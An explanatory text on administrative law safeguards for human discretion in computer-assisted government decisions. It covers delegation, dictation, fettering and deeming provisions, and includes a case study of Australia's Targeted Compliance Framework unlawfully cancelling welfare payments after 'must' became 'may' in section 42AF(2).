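# Legal safeguards for human discretion when computers assist administrative decisions

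## Why the law requires a person to decide

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under a legal power, that affects someone's rights, payments, permissions or duties. Examples include decisions about licences, pensions, visas and tax penalties. Administrative law controls how officials make these decisions, and most of the rules that matter for computers predate the computers that now assist officials. Courts developed them in disputes over a wharf, a factory, a gravel pit and some gas cylinders, where the concern was that an official had left the decision to somebody else or to a rule book.

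Suppose an Act of Parliament creates a licence for driving instructors. The Commissioner of Road Safety *may* license an applicant who has held a full driver licence for three years, has passed the instructor course and is a fit and proper person. The Commissioner *must* refuse anyone whose own driver licence is suspended. One applicant has held her full licence for three years, has passed the course and is not suspended. She also has a theft conviction from eight years ago, when she was nineteen.

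### Where the power comes from

The Commissioner has no general authority to choose who teaches people to drive. *The new machinery of government*, a 2021 report by the NSW Ombudsman to the New South Wales parliament, explains that an official may do only what the law authorises, whereas a citizen may generally do anything it does not prohibit. The Commissioner's authority comes from the Act and is limited by the Act's words and purposes, so a refusal on a ground outside them is open to challenge, even if it seems sensible.

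In the Act, "must" creates a duty. If the applicant's driver licence is suspended, only one outcome is lawful, even if the Commissioner sympathises with her. "May" usually signals a discretion, which is a legal power to choose between outcomes once the conditions for using it are met. The Commissioner could license an eligible applicant, refuse her, or perhaps license her on condition that she works under supervision for six months.

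Whether someone is a "fit and proper person" is an evaluative judgement, which requires weighing the facts as well as checking them. Two careful officials could read the same file, give the old theft different weight and reach different conclusions. Parliament could remove the discretion by requiring the Commissioner to license every applicant she found fit and proper. She would then have a duty in the strict sense, but somebody would still have to decide what the theft shows about the applicant's character now. The NSW Ombudsman distinguishes evaluative judgement from discretion but then, like most Australian guidance, uses "discretion" loosely for both.

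Federal Court judge Melissa Perry and Alexander Smith write in *iDecide* (2014) that Parliament leaves these things open so that an official can reach the result that best serves the purpose of the power in the individual case and fits with fairness and common sense. The NSW Ombudsman adds the constitutional argument that by choosing "may", Parliament gives up some control over individual outcomes but also forbids officials to fill the gap with fixed rules that Parliament chose not to make. If Parliament had wanted to bar anyone with a theft conviction for ten years, for example, it could have written that into the Act.

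The 2019 edition of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, a guide for federal agencies, acknowledges that broad discretions cost more to administer and risk inconsistency. Much of the appeal of computers in this field comes from the wish to reduce that cost and risk.

### The authorised official must decide

The Act names the Commissioner as the decision-maker, but the Commissioner may receive twenty thousand applications a year. Parliament usually allows for this by letting the named office-holder delegate the power in writing to other people or positions. A delegate decides in their own right and is responsible for the decision. The authorised official is the person empowered by the statute or a valid delegation. If a clerk outside the delegation refuses an application, the refusal may be invalid even if all the reasons for it are sound.

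The NSW Ombudsman considers that only a legal person, meaning a human being or a recognised entity such as a statutory corporation, can receive a delegated statutory power. A computer program is neither, so the Commissioner cannot add it to the instrument of delegation.

Officials can also act for their superiors without an instrument of delegation. The authority for this is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1943. The wartime government had requisitioned a factory under regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The Minister of Works could exercise that power for them, but an official in the ministry had signed the order. The owners argued that the minister had never considered the matter. The court nevertheless upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally,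 that an official's act in the department is legally the minister's own act, and that the minister answers to Parliament for it.

*Carltona* therefore lets an office-holder share a power widely within a department, but not give it away. The NSW Ombudsman stresses that the named official must keep control of the function and remain accountable for it, and that the principle rests on practical necessity, not just efficiency. It also notes that lawyers doubt whether the principle covers non-routine or discretionary steps.

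The NSW Ombudsman thinks the reasoning behind the principle is general enough to support some uses of computers, since an official who cannot personally perform every step has no obvious need to rely only on human helpers. But the courts have so far applied the principle only to human agents. Many tools are easier to justify as inputs to an official's own decision. Officials have always relied on calculators and outside experts, and an official deciding a compensation claim may adopt a doctor's assessment of the claimant's impairment. A program that calculates how long an applicant has held her licence seems acceptable on this basis, though a program that rates her character is much harder to treat as a calculator.

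### The official must not act under dictation

The person the law names to make a decision must actually make it, not just sign it. In *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company appealed to the Minister of Housing after the local authority refused it planning permission to dig gravel from farmland in England. The minister dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was to keep land in certain protected farming areas closed to mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture opposed it, as he did in this case. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because Parliament had given the appeal to the Minister of Housing, but the Minister of Agriculture had in effect decided it.

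Lawyers call this acting under dictation, which means deciding as someone or something else directs, without exercising one's own judgement. The rule against it still allows officials to take advice. The housing minister could have asked for the agriculture minister's opinion, given it great weight and, after looking at the case as a whole, agreed with it, but he could not give his colleague a veto. The NSW Ombudsman notes that, even without an order, an official who merely feels obliged to follow another person's wishes can break the rule, and admits that considering a view and obeying it can be hard to distinguish.

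A program could take the place of the agriculture minister in *Lavender*. For example, a licensing office might buy a tool that scores applicants, and staff might come to understand that nobody with a red score gets a licence. A delegate then refuses an applicant who scored red without opening the file. The NSW Ombudsman knew of no case in which a court had applied the dictation rule directly to a machine. But the defect in *Lavender* lay in what the deciding minister failed to do, and on that reasoning the Ombudsman concluded that an official who unreflectively adopts the output of "someone or something else" may be acting unlawfully. It therefore does not help the delegate much to object that software has no wishes for an official to obey.

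### A policy may guide but not bind

Suppose instead that the delegate follows the office's own written policy of refusing anyone with a dishonesty conviction in the past ten years. Nobody has dictated the decision, but the policy may fetter the delegate's discretion. Fettering means binding a discretion in advance by a rule, policy or program that officials apply without regard to the individual case.

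The classic statement comes from *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch Ltd* (1919). Kynoch owned land on the Thames and wanted a licence to build a deep-water wharf. The Authority refused, largely because Parliament had given the Authority itself the job of providing such facilities. Lord Justice Bankes said that a public body may honestly adopt a policy, tell an applicant what it is, and say that it will refuse unless the case is exceptional, but it may not resolve to refuse every application of a certain kind, whoever makes it, without a hearing. Kynoch lost because the Authority had considered its application.

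Half a century later, the House of Lords in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970) showed how firm a policy can be. The case, reported in 1971, is also called *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, after the department that first held the power. The Board could make grants towards firms' capital spending, and its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each. The company complained that the Board had never properly considered the merits of its claim.

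British Oxygen also lost. Lord Reid, borrowing the phrase from Bankes, held that anyone exercising a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears to an application". But he accepted that a large department handling many similar requests will develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, and he saw no objection so long as the department would listen to anyone with something new to say. Viscount Dilhorne went further and questioned the point of making officials consider applications that their policy was bound to defeat. The best argument against taking the fettering rule too seriously is still that listening may change nothing. But sometimes it does change the decision, and nobody can tell in advance which applicant will be the exception.

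The NSW Ombudsman lists the conditions under which courts accept policies of this sort. A policy must serve the purposes of the Act, leave the full range of choices open, and not rewrite or narrow the Act's criteria. Officials must be free to depart from the policy and must not treat it as settling the case regardless of the merits. Within those limits, policies are useful because they keep outcomes from depending on which official handles the case.

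So the delegate may start from the ten-year policy. She must then read what the applicant has sent about the eight years since the theft and consider whether it justifies an exception, though she may still refuse. But an online form that rejects every applicant who enters a conviction less than ten years old, and gives them no way to reach an official, is close to the conduct that Bankes described. The difference is that the form applies the policy before any official has had a chance to hear the applicant.

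### Automated and assisted decisions

Computers enter decisions in several ways, and the legal risk depends on which. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts Australia's federal legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), last updated on 5 March 2026, covers five forms. In the licensing office they would look like this:

- the system itself issues or refuses the licence;
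- it recommends refusal to the delegate;
- it supports the delegate as she works, for instance with commentary on what "fit and proper" means;
- it generates a summary of the file or a preliminary assessment;
- it automates part of the fact-finding, for instance by matching the applicant's name against the register of suspensions.

OPC groups all five under "automated decision making", but a narrower term is more useful for the three old rules. In an automated decision, a computer program determines the outcome with no meaningful human involvement. In an assisted decision, an official decides after receiving a program's recommendation, score, summary or draft. OPC holds that a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and that the legislation must name a responsible human being. Legislation typically does this through a deeming provision, a clause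 that treats the computer's output as that person's decision.

A system's label does not settle whether the program or a person makes the decision. A data match sounds like clerical help, but if it reports a suspension, the Act requires refusal, so the program determines the outcome unless somebody checks the match. Even when a program produces a full draft refusal, the delegate may read the file, disagree and grant the licence.

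Meaningful human involvement separates the two. It requires a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. More recent guidance, the NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, suggests that this person may also need to understand how the system works, and must be able in practice to reject its output. Replacing a program's result with a different one is called an override. If an official's queue leaves her forty seconds per file, her formal power to override results is of no practical use.

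Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output instead of checking it oneself, even when there is time to check. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe it as well documented and as a particular risk in partly automated government systems. John McMillan, then Commonwealth Ombudsman, had seen it in complaints years earlier. When he launched the first federal guide to such systems, McMillan (2007), in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, observed that if a system has no record of a person's letter, officers will often trust the system, even when the record is missing because of a data entry error.

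The technology these terms describe has also changed. Early systems mostly applied rules that a programmer had written. Sales (2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses "AI" for self-directed and self-adaptive systems that do work that once required human intelligence and on-the-spot judgement. Such a system can produce a plausible paragraph on the applicant's character, which a table of rules could not. Writing that paragraph does not make the program an authorised official, and the delegate still has to decide whether she agrees with it.

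### Merits review and judicial review

A refused applicant in Australia may have two ways to challenge the result. One is merits review, in which a reviewer or tribunal makes the decision again and decides what the correct or preferable outcome is. It can consider new references, view the theft more leniently and grant the licence itself. Merits review is available only where a statute provides for it.

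In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one, so it does not decide whether the applicant would make a good driving instructor. It considers whether the delegate had the power to make the decision, whether the hearing was fair and whether the delegate truly exercised the discretion. A decision made under dictation or with fettered discretion fails on the third question. If the decision was unlawful, the court will normally set it aside and send the application back, and a delegate who then considers the case properly may lawfully refuse it again.

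The Australian version of this system is fairly young. According to Perry (2010), before the reforms of the 1970s federal public law consisted of the High Court and a few specialist tribunals, and people with a grievance relied mainly on ministers and Parliament. The designers of those reforms had human officials in mind.

### Report 46 and the Ombudsman's guide

The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on federal administrative law, seems to have been the first body to apply the old rules systematically to computers. It published Report No. 46, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, in November 2004. By then agencies were already using automation extensively. The Council's stocktake, which McMillan summarised, included systems that set welfare payments and tax penalties, but also systems that evaluated commercial tenders and ranked defence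 officers for promotion, which almost certainly involved judgement.

The volume and complexity of decisions pushed agencies to use computers. *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, a CIO Australia news report on the release, cites the Council's figure of 4,402,527 reviews of eligibility and entitlement by the welfare agency Centrelink in the 2003 financial year. The Department of Veterans' Affairs had a system that led staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were deciding 30 per cent more claims, so sending them back to paper would not have been a sensible reform.

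The Council set out 27 best-practice principles based on the values of lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. It said that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary elements, and that agencies should not automate the exercise of a discretion. A system may help an official exercise a discretion, provided it does not fetter that discretion by steering her towards a particular outcome. In the licensing office, a program could check the three years and the certificate, then set out the matters bearing on fitness and leave the delegate to judge it.

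Some thought this too generous. CIO Australia quoted the National Welfare Rights Network, an advocacy group for people on benefits, which argued that no logic tree could cover every possibility in a discretionary decision and that rule-based systems had no place in administrative decision-making. This is a strong argument against automating discretion, and the Council largely agreed. But it does not justify ruling out a program that adds up three years of licence history, because that calculation involves no discretion.

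A working group of federal agencies turned the principles into a guide in February 2007, with a checklist of 120 questions for people building systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department revised the guide in 2019 and again in March 2025. It is not binding in itself, and the Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of digital standards, only "encourage[s]" Commonwealth bodies to apply it.

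The latest edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), keeps the Council's view on discretion and identifies fettering, irrational outcomes and the mishandling of relevant and irrelevant considerations as legal risks. It is more cautious than the 2019 edition, which advised agencies to pay particular attention to steps involving judgement and to consider consulting an administrative lawyer. It now advises them to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally.

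The guide lists recommending a decision among the ordinary uses of an automated system, but the Council, whose work the guide is based on, had warned against guiding an official to a particular outcome where she has a discretion. The two positions may be compatible if recommendations are limited to factual criteria. A screen that displays "three-year requirement met" leaves the official's discretion intact, but one that displays "refuse" may not, depending largely on what she does next.

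The principles on review start from the agency's duty, in McMillan's account, to make sure its decisions are lawful whether or not anyone complains. The agency must also answer to courts, tribunals and the Ombudsman. Staff should therefore be able to check the system's rules and results by hand. The system should keep a full record of the steps behind each decision, and the notice to the applicant should explain how to challenge it. Under the 2025 edition, agencies should likewise provide avenues of review and be able to document and explain each decision to a tribunal or court.

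Errors were a concern from the start, because a program repeats its mistakes. *Computer says "no"* (Hogan-Doran, 2017) recounts four sources of error that the Council saw when officials or systems apply legislation: the range of provisions, their structure, the meaning of their terms and the exercise of discretion. A structural error can be as small as a programmer reading "or" where the Act has "and" between licensing conditions. The office will then consistently license people who have never passed the course.

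The 2007 guide met this danger mainly with testing and quality control. The 2025 edition adds remediation, which means finding the people affected by an error, correcting the decisions made about them and compensating them for their losses. Remediation was not in the 2019 edition's summary checklist. Since then, Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised false welfare debts, has led to repayments and inquiries in Australia. Agencies should now be able to measure the scale of a system's errors and correct them without waiting for complaints. Where decisions could seriously harm people, agencies should have a remediation plan ready beforehand.

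## Separating rules from judgement in a decision

The Administrative Review Council advised agencies to automate the non-discretionary parts of a decision and leave the discretion to an official. Statutes do not label these parts, and one sentence of an Act can contain a date to look up, a sum to work out, an opinion to form and a choice to make. An agency has to separate them before anyone writes code, and again whenever the Act changes. Two Australian agencies failed to do so when Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in a welfare law in 2022, and they then unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments.

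### Marking up the power

The analyst should start from the current Act and its instruments rather than an office manual or existing program, which may already contain the mistake she is looking for. She splits each sentence at every "if", "and" and "or", puts each condition on its own line, and puts the outcome last. Then she marks each line as one of four kinds of step.

| Kind of step | What it involves | Usual wording | Driving-instructor example |
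|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to check | Finding out whether something is so | Dates, ages, amounts, "holds", "has completed" | Has she passed the course? |
| Rule to apply | Reaching the one result the Act attaches to the facts | "Must", "must not", rates and formulas | Refuse anyone whose driver licence is suspended |
| Evaluative judgement | Weighing the facts against a standard | "Reasonable", "appropriate", "fit and proper" | Is she a fit and proper person? |
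| Discretion | Choosing between lawful outcomes | "May", "may determine" | License her, refuse her or impose a condition |

A provision's wording is only a first guide to whether it calls for judgement. The phrase "The Commissioner is satisfied that" can introduce a judgement about character or a simple check of someone's age. Even a plain fact can need careful weighing of evidence, for example if the applicant and the training school disagree about whether she sat the final test.

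If careful officials who understand the law could still disagree about the answer to a doubtful line, a person should deal with it. If the Act still allows more than one outcome after the applicant has met, or failed, every condition, the official has a discretion and must exercise it as a separate step.

That last step is easy to overlook. An official who has spent an hour deciding that somebody's excuse is not reasonable will probably feel that she has decided the case. She has if the provision uses "must", but if it uses "may", she still has to decide what to do about it.

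Finally, the analyst writes beside each line who or what performs it and which record shows that it was done. Any judgement or discretion without a person listed beside it is a gap. She should repeat the exercise whenever the Act, an instrument or the software changes.

### Section 42AF(2) before and after April 2022

Since July 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments, job searches and other tasks that their payments depend on. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether to reduce or cancel them. Contracted employment services providers set most job seekers' tasks and report failures.

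A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether the person is capable of the tasks, the job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. On the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the lowest ordinary rate of JobSeeker Payment as $715.10 a fortnight, so a cancellation cost at least $1,430. The same report cites an estimated poverty line of $978 a fortnight for a single adult.

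Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary of DEWR reduce or cancel a person's payment if two conditions are met. The Secretary must be satisfied, in accordance with a separate legal instrument, that the person has persistently committed failures, and the person must have failed to satisfy the Secretary that there was a reasonable excuse for the latest one. An amendment changed "must" to "may" from 8 April 2022, so the Secretary is no longer required to reduce or cancel the payment when both conditions are met. Officials at Services Australia make the decision as delegates.

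| Step | Kind | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law from 8 April 2022 | What happened until July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the person miss a required task? | Fact | Required | Required | An official investigated |
| 2. Have the failures been persistent? | Mostly a rule, set by the instrument | Required | Required | The framework counted failures |
| 3. Was there a reasonable excuse? | Evaluative judgement | Required | Required | An official decided |
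| 4. Is cancellation the right response? | Discretion | No such step | Required | **Nobody considered it** |
| 5. Cancel the payment | Rule before, result of step 4 after | Automatic consequence of steps 1 to 3 | Only if the official chooses it | The system cancelled once the official recorded the failure |

Step 2 shows why the wording is only a first guess. "Persistently" seems to call for judgement, but the Act ties it to an instrument, and in practice the framework counts demerits. The count still depends on judgement, because each of the five demerits should rest on a finding, often by a provider, that the job seeker had no valid reason, such as illness, domestic violence or unsafe housing.

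The government's explanatory memorandum illustrated the purpose of step 4 with a job seeker who misses a morning appointment with her provider but attends later the same day. Suppose she had overslept, and this was her third failure in the Penalty Zone. An official could fairly find that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse. That finding would have decided the case under the old law, but the new law also required the official to consider whether to leave her without a payment for four weeks over an appointment she had attended late. The memorandum said the Secretary could now decline to impose a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response".

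None of this happened in practice. When an official rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the system immediately cancelled the payment, as it had since 2018. The system gave officials no way to exercise the discretion, and they did not try to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful, even though the Act has a deeming provision for decisions made by a program.

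So an official had taken part in each case and had made a real judgement about the excuse. Anyone who checked only whether a human was involved would have missed the defect. Comparing the steps in the process with the steps in the Act reveals it.

The law entitled each of the 964 people to have an official properly consider whether to cancel their payments. With that consideration, some would probably have kept their payments, but officials might still have cancelled many, since everyone in the group had reached a third penalty.

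### Why two agencies missed it

DEWR had not expected the amendment to change anything. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the aim was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Officials already restored a cancelled payment promptly if they accepted an excuse soon after the cancellation, and the word "may" gave that practice better legal support. The explanatory memorandum also indicated that processes would stay the same.

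This is the best defence of the agencies, and it explains why nobody rewrote the software. But it relies on the drafters' intentions, and the agencies had to administer the law Parliament enacted. The section gave officials a broad new discretion and did not limit what they could take into account. The agencies updated one legal instrument, the 2018 determination on non-compliance, but changed no other policy or process.

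DEWR's policy team instructed the lawyers who worked on the amendment, but neither team asked the other about automation. The policy staff knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and thought the lawyers understood how this process operated. The lawyers knew that the new wording did not suit automation. They thought the policy staff understood its effect, and gave no legal consideration to automated cancellations. DEWR later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

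Services Australia nearly caught the problem. On 23 April 2021, about a month before the Bill reached Parliament, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the Bill was meant to support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia pursued its questions further, or of how it had satisfied itself about them.

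DEWR said it had also consulted other agencies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. Outsiders would have struggled to help anyway, because they could read the Bill but could not have known that recording a failure triggered a cancellation unless DEWR told them.

Quality checks did not find the error either. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, which are the agency's statement of what the program should do. The software could pass this test while the business rules reflected a repealed version of the Act. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported decisions, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so those decisions were unlikely to stand out.

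In its guide, the Ombudsman tells agencies to begin testing from "the first level of legislative rules", to test again each time they modify a system, and to keep monitoring its decisions. In this case the system had not changed when the law did, so testing only at software releases would have missed the problem. The agency also needs to repeat its tests whenever the statute changes.

Parliament had tried to provide a more general safeguard by requiring the Secretary, in the amending Act, to make a digital protections framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted and consulted on one during 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023, the Secretary deferred the framework to match government-wide work on automated decisions. By August 2025, more than three years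 after the duty began, there was still no framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that DEWR wanted consistency but pointed out that it could have made the framework and revised it later. The draft called for quality assurance of technological processes, which might have led someone to compare the system with the Act.

### From the first warning to the pause

The error went undetected for about seventeen months, and DEWR then took almost ten more to stop the cancellations. The main dates are these:

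- **8 April 2022:** The new discretion takes effect. The system continues to cancel payments automatically.
- **September 2023:** External lawyers raise the problem while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR takes almost six weeks to ask formally for initial advice on it.
- **March 2024:** DEWR receives draft advice.
- **4 July 2024:** The Secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2), without a public announcement.
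- **September 2024:** The lawyers finalise their advice. On 24 September DEWR also pauses cancellations under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to.
- **27 November 2024:** DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office. The Secretary follows on 4 December.

In DEWR's favour, it paused the cancellations before it had final legal advice, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the first warning in September 2023 was enough to require a pause. But by March 2024 the draft advice had made the risk much more certain, and the Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted then. Instead, DEWR "chose to continue the status quo" until July, which left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman's view seems right, because DEWR could have resumed cancellations later if the lawyers had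 cleared them, but a job seeker without savings could not easily make up for four weeks without income.

Another 45 people lost payments under section 42AM after DEWR had decided to pause such cancellations. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. The agencies have since begun to contact and compensate people affected by the section 42AF(2) cancellations.

### What Deloitte found in the system

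DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports no evidence that the system had ever contained a function for discretionary decisions, or that anyone had disabled one. The system seemed to have been set up to fully automate decisions across the whole caseload. This fits the Ombudsman's account, because section 42AF(2) allowed no discretion in 2018.

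Deloitte also could not trace the business rules back to the Act or to policy. Rules that expressed legal requirements were mixed with rules that only made the software run, and nothing distinguished them. Over the years, programmers had bypassed the system's rules engine by writing fixes directly into the program, and these had grown into thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. When a provision in such a system changes from "must" to "may", nobody can reliably find the code that depended on "must".

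DEWR had described three earlier problems, affecting 1,326 people, as IT defects. Deloitte disagreed about two of them, where the code worked as intended but its designers had translated the policy badly in 2018. In one of these, the system moved 88 people towards penalties while an assessment of their capability was still pending. As with the missing discretion, the process moved on without a judgement that should have come first.

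Deloitte nevertheless argued against suspending the whole framework. It compared the 1,326 people affected over five years with a caseload of more than 640,000 a month, and put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent, against 5 to 6.5 per cent for people processing data by hand. This comparison is weak because the rate seems to count every person again each month, including the large majority who faced no penalty, and because the 1,326 exclude the 964 unlawful cancellations. For a job seeker whose payment the system cancelled under section 42AF(2), the relevant fact is that officials routinely did not exercise their discretion.

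The review warrants some caution for other reasons too. Deloitte had restricted access to old code, could not validate live data and gave no legal opinions. In September 2025 a DEWR deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to the firm about errors in its work. Deloitte corrected citations and wording in the statement that month and said that its findings had not changed. The full report, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), received further corrections in February 2026. But the central finding does not depend on Deloitte alone, since both agencies had told the Ombudsman that they had not changed the automated process after the amendment.

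The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations under section 42AF(2) stay paused until the Secretary was satisfied that the agencies had fixed the errors, and DEWR agreed. On 19 October 2026 the Secretary announced that cancellation powers would return a week later. The department said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Five advocacy organisations objected, arguing in a joint statement that important questions remained unanswered (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*). The Centre also noted that more than 80,000 cancellations were made under the paused rules in a single year, so the powers must reach well beyond the 964 cases.

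Training would help officials recognise the discretion, but it would not be enough if recording a failure still cancelled the payment before they could exercise it. The software has to wait for a separate decision at step 4 before cancelling the payment.

### Whether discretion moves to the programmers

The method assumes that an analyst can draw a line between rules and judgement. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis made the well-known argument that automation blurs this line, because discretion moves to the people who write the program. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updated the argument with Dutch examples.

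One account describes three stages in the automation of administrative decisions. At first, "street-level" officials met applicants and decided each case themselves, with few detailed rules and little outside supervision. Then computers guided more of the work, and the officials became "screen-level" staff who mainly entered forms and checked results. In the third stage, the "system-level bureaucracy", the program makes most decisions and its designers make the important choices. In 2014 computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The designers of such systems translate legislation into software and so settle in advance how the law will apply to people they never meet.

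Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, makes a similar point about powers that clearly involve discretion. If a health authority automates its waiting list, it must tell the program how much weight to give to age, the severity of the condition and any other relevant factors. A doctor or official used to balance these factors for each patient, but the authority now balances them once, for everybody, when it configures the system. After that, the program only adds up the scores, so the analyst would mark this stage as a rule if she looked at it alone.

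The person who makes the choice may not notice it. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a town that asks a private company for software to plan its bus routes. The program could aim for shorter journeys, lower costs or wider coverage, and moving one stop by 900 metres might improve the network while making life harder for some residents. If the town accepts the one plan it receives, a technician may have made a political choice on its behalf. She suggests the town ask for several plans with different weightings and choose between them.

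The same thing can happen with a step that looks purely factual. If the driving-instructor applicant once forgot to renew her own licence and had none for five weeks, does her three-year period start again? A clerk would probably have asked someone, but a programmer has to pick an answer, perhaps without realising there is a question.

The observation is sound, and it gives analysts reason to be suspicious of any line they have marked "rule". It is less clear that discretion in the legal sense moves to the designers. How to count the five weeks depends on what the Act means. The programmer has no legal power to choose the answer she prefers, and a court can correct the one she gives. Setting the weights on the waiting list does involve a choice, but by fixing them in advance the authority has in effect adopted a policy, and the rule against fettering applies to it. Ferrari Zumbini herself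 notes that English courts could treat an excessively rigid algorithm as a fetter. On this view, the designers' influence is a reason to keep looking for the official's discretion, and does not show that the official has lost it.

Some researchers also doubt that officials lose as much practical freedom as the argument suggests. A 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, discussed by Zouridis and colleagues, found that staff in system-level bureaucracies could still interpret rules and make choices, but that computers hid this from their managers. The Australian officials who judged excuses had similar discretion at step 3. The older arrangement was not always better for applicants, either. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch women students once received smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. A published formula would at least have made that assumption easier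 to see and challenge.

Section 42AF(2) is a poor fit for the argument that automation moves discretion from officials to a system's designers. In 2018 the Act said "must", so the designers had no discretion to take over. Parliament created a discretion in 2022, but nobody exercised it, because no programmer weighed job seekers' circumstances in advance and no official did so afterwards. An agency that looked only for choices hidden in its code could have missed this, since the fault was the absence of a choice.

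For every line that a program performs, the analyst should therefore also record the choices its designers made, who approved them and under what authority. In the licensing office, the entry for "three years" would show who decided how to treat a lapsed licence and on whose legal advice. The entry for a waiting-list score would name the person who set the weights and the official who can depart from the result.

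## Giving the computer's part a legal basis

Once an agency has marked up its Act line by line and knows which steps a program will perform, it needs a legal basis for each step. Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines in New South Wales, let a program order banks to hand over money from people's accounts without first establishing that legal basis. The program issued these orders for more than three years without an official deciding to issue any particular one.

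### When a program needs statutory authority

Much office software needs no authority from Parliament. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, gives the example of a system that allocates a minister's correspondence to the staff who handle it. The licensing office could likewise use software to sort applications by date or send reminders without a change to the Act.

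The Commissioner cannot delegate her power to software, so a program that issues or refuses licences by itself needs a provision that gives its decisions a legal basis. Without one, an applicant whom the program refuses has not been refused by anyone with the power to do so.

Most tools fall between these two cases. The NSW Ombudsman thinks that an official usually needs no express permission to use technology to exercise a power, so a clause that merely grants permission may add little. On this view, the need for authority depends on whether an official still makes the decision, which can be hard to tell. The Attorney-General's Department describes a process in which a computer recommends an outcome and an official signs it without significant analysis of their own. The Department classes this as a step towards a decision, but accepts that some steps influence the outcome so strongly that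 they may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision. An agency with such a process should either give the official a real decision to make or ask Parliament for authority.

Parliament has often authorised automated decisions in legislation. The department's desktop review found 46 instances of federal Acts with such provisions, in fields that include welfare, migration, biosecurity and aged care. Drafters wrote the provisions one at a time over more than two decades, and they vary in scope. Some cover only specified decisions, while others cover every decision under an Act or extend to administrative actions such as opening an investigation. If the licensing Act let a program make "decisions", for example, the Commissioner could not safely assume that the program may also choose which instructors to investigate.

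### What section 6A does

One of the oldest of these provisions is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which Parliament added in 2001. Its heading reads "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The section has two parts:

- The first allows the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, to arrange for the use of computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law.
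- The second is the deeming provision. It treats a decision that a program makes under such an arrangement as the Secretary's own decision.

The Secretary therefore has to make an arrangement and keep control of the program. If a project team switches on a program that no arrangement covers, the second part does not apply to the program's output. If an arrangement covers the program, the decision belongs to the Secretary, not to the programmer or the contractor who supplied the software.

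This is a legal fiction, since the Secretary has probably never heard of the claimant, but it is useful. It provides a decision-maker who has the necessary power, and gives the claimant a decision to challenge and an office-holder who must answer for it.

Treating a program's decision as the Secretary's does not make it a good decision. If the program applies the wrong payment rate, the Secretary is taken to have made a decision at the wrong rate. The NSW Ombudsman warns that a general authority to use a program does not authorise biased results, irrelevant considerations or breaches of privacy law, and that agencies may wrongly think it does. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an agency needs authority to make the decision and separate authority to automate it. Section 6A can supply only the authority to automate.

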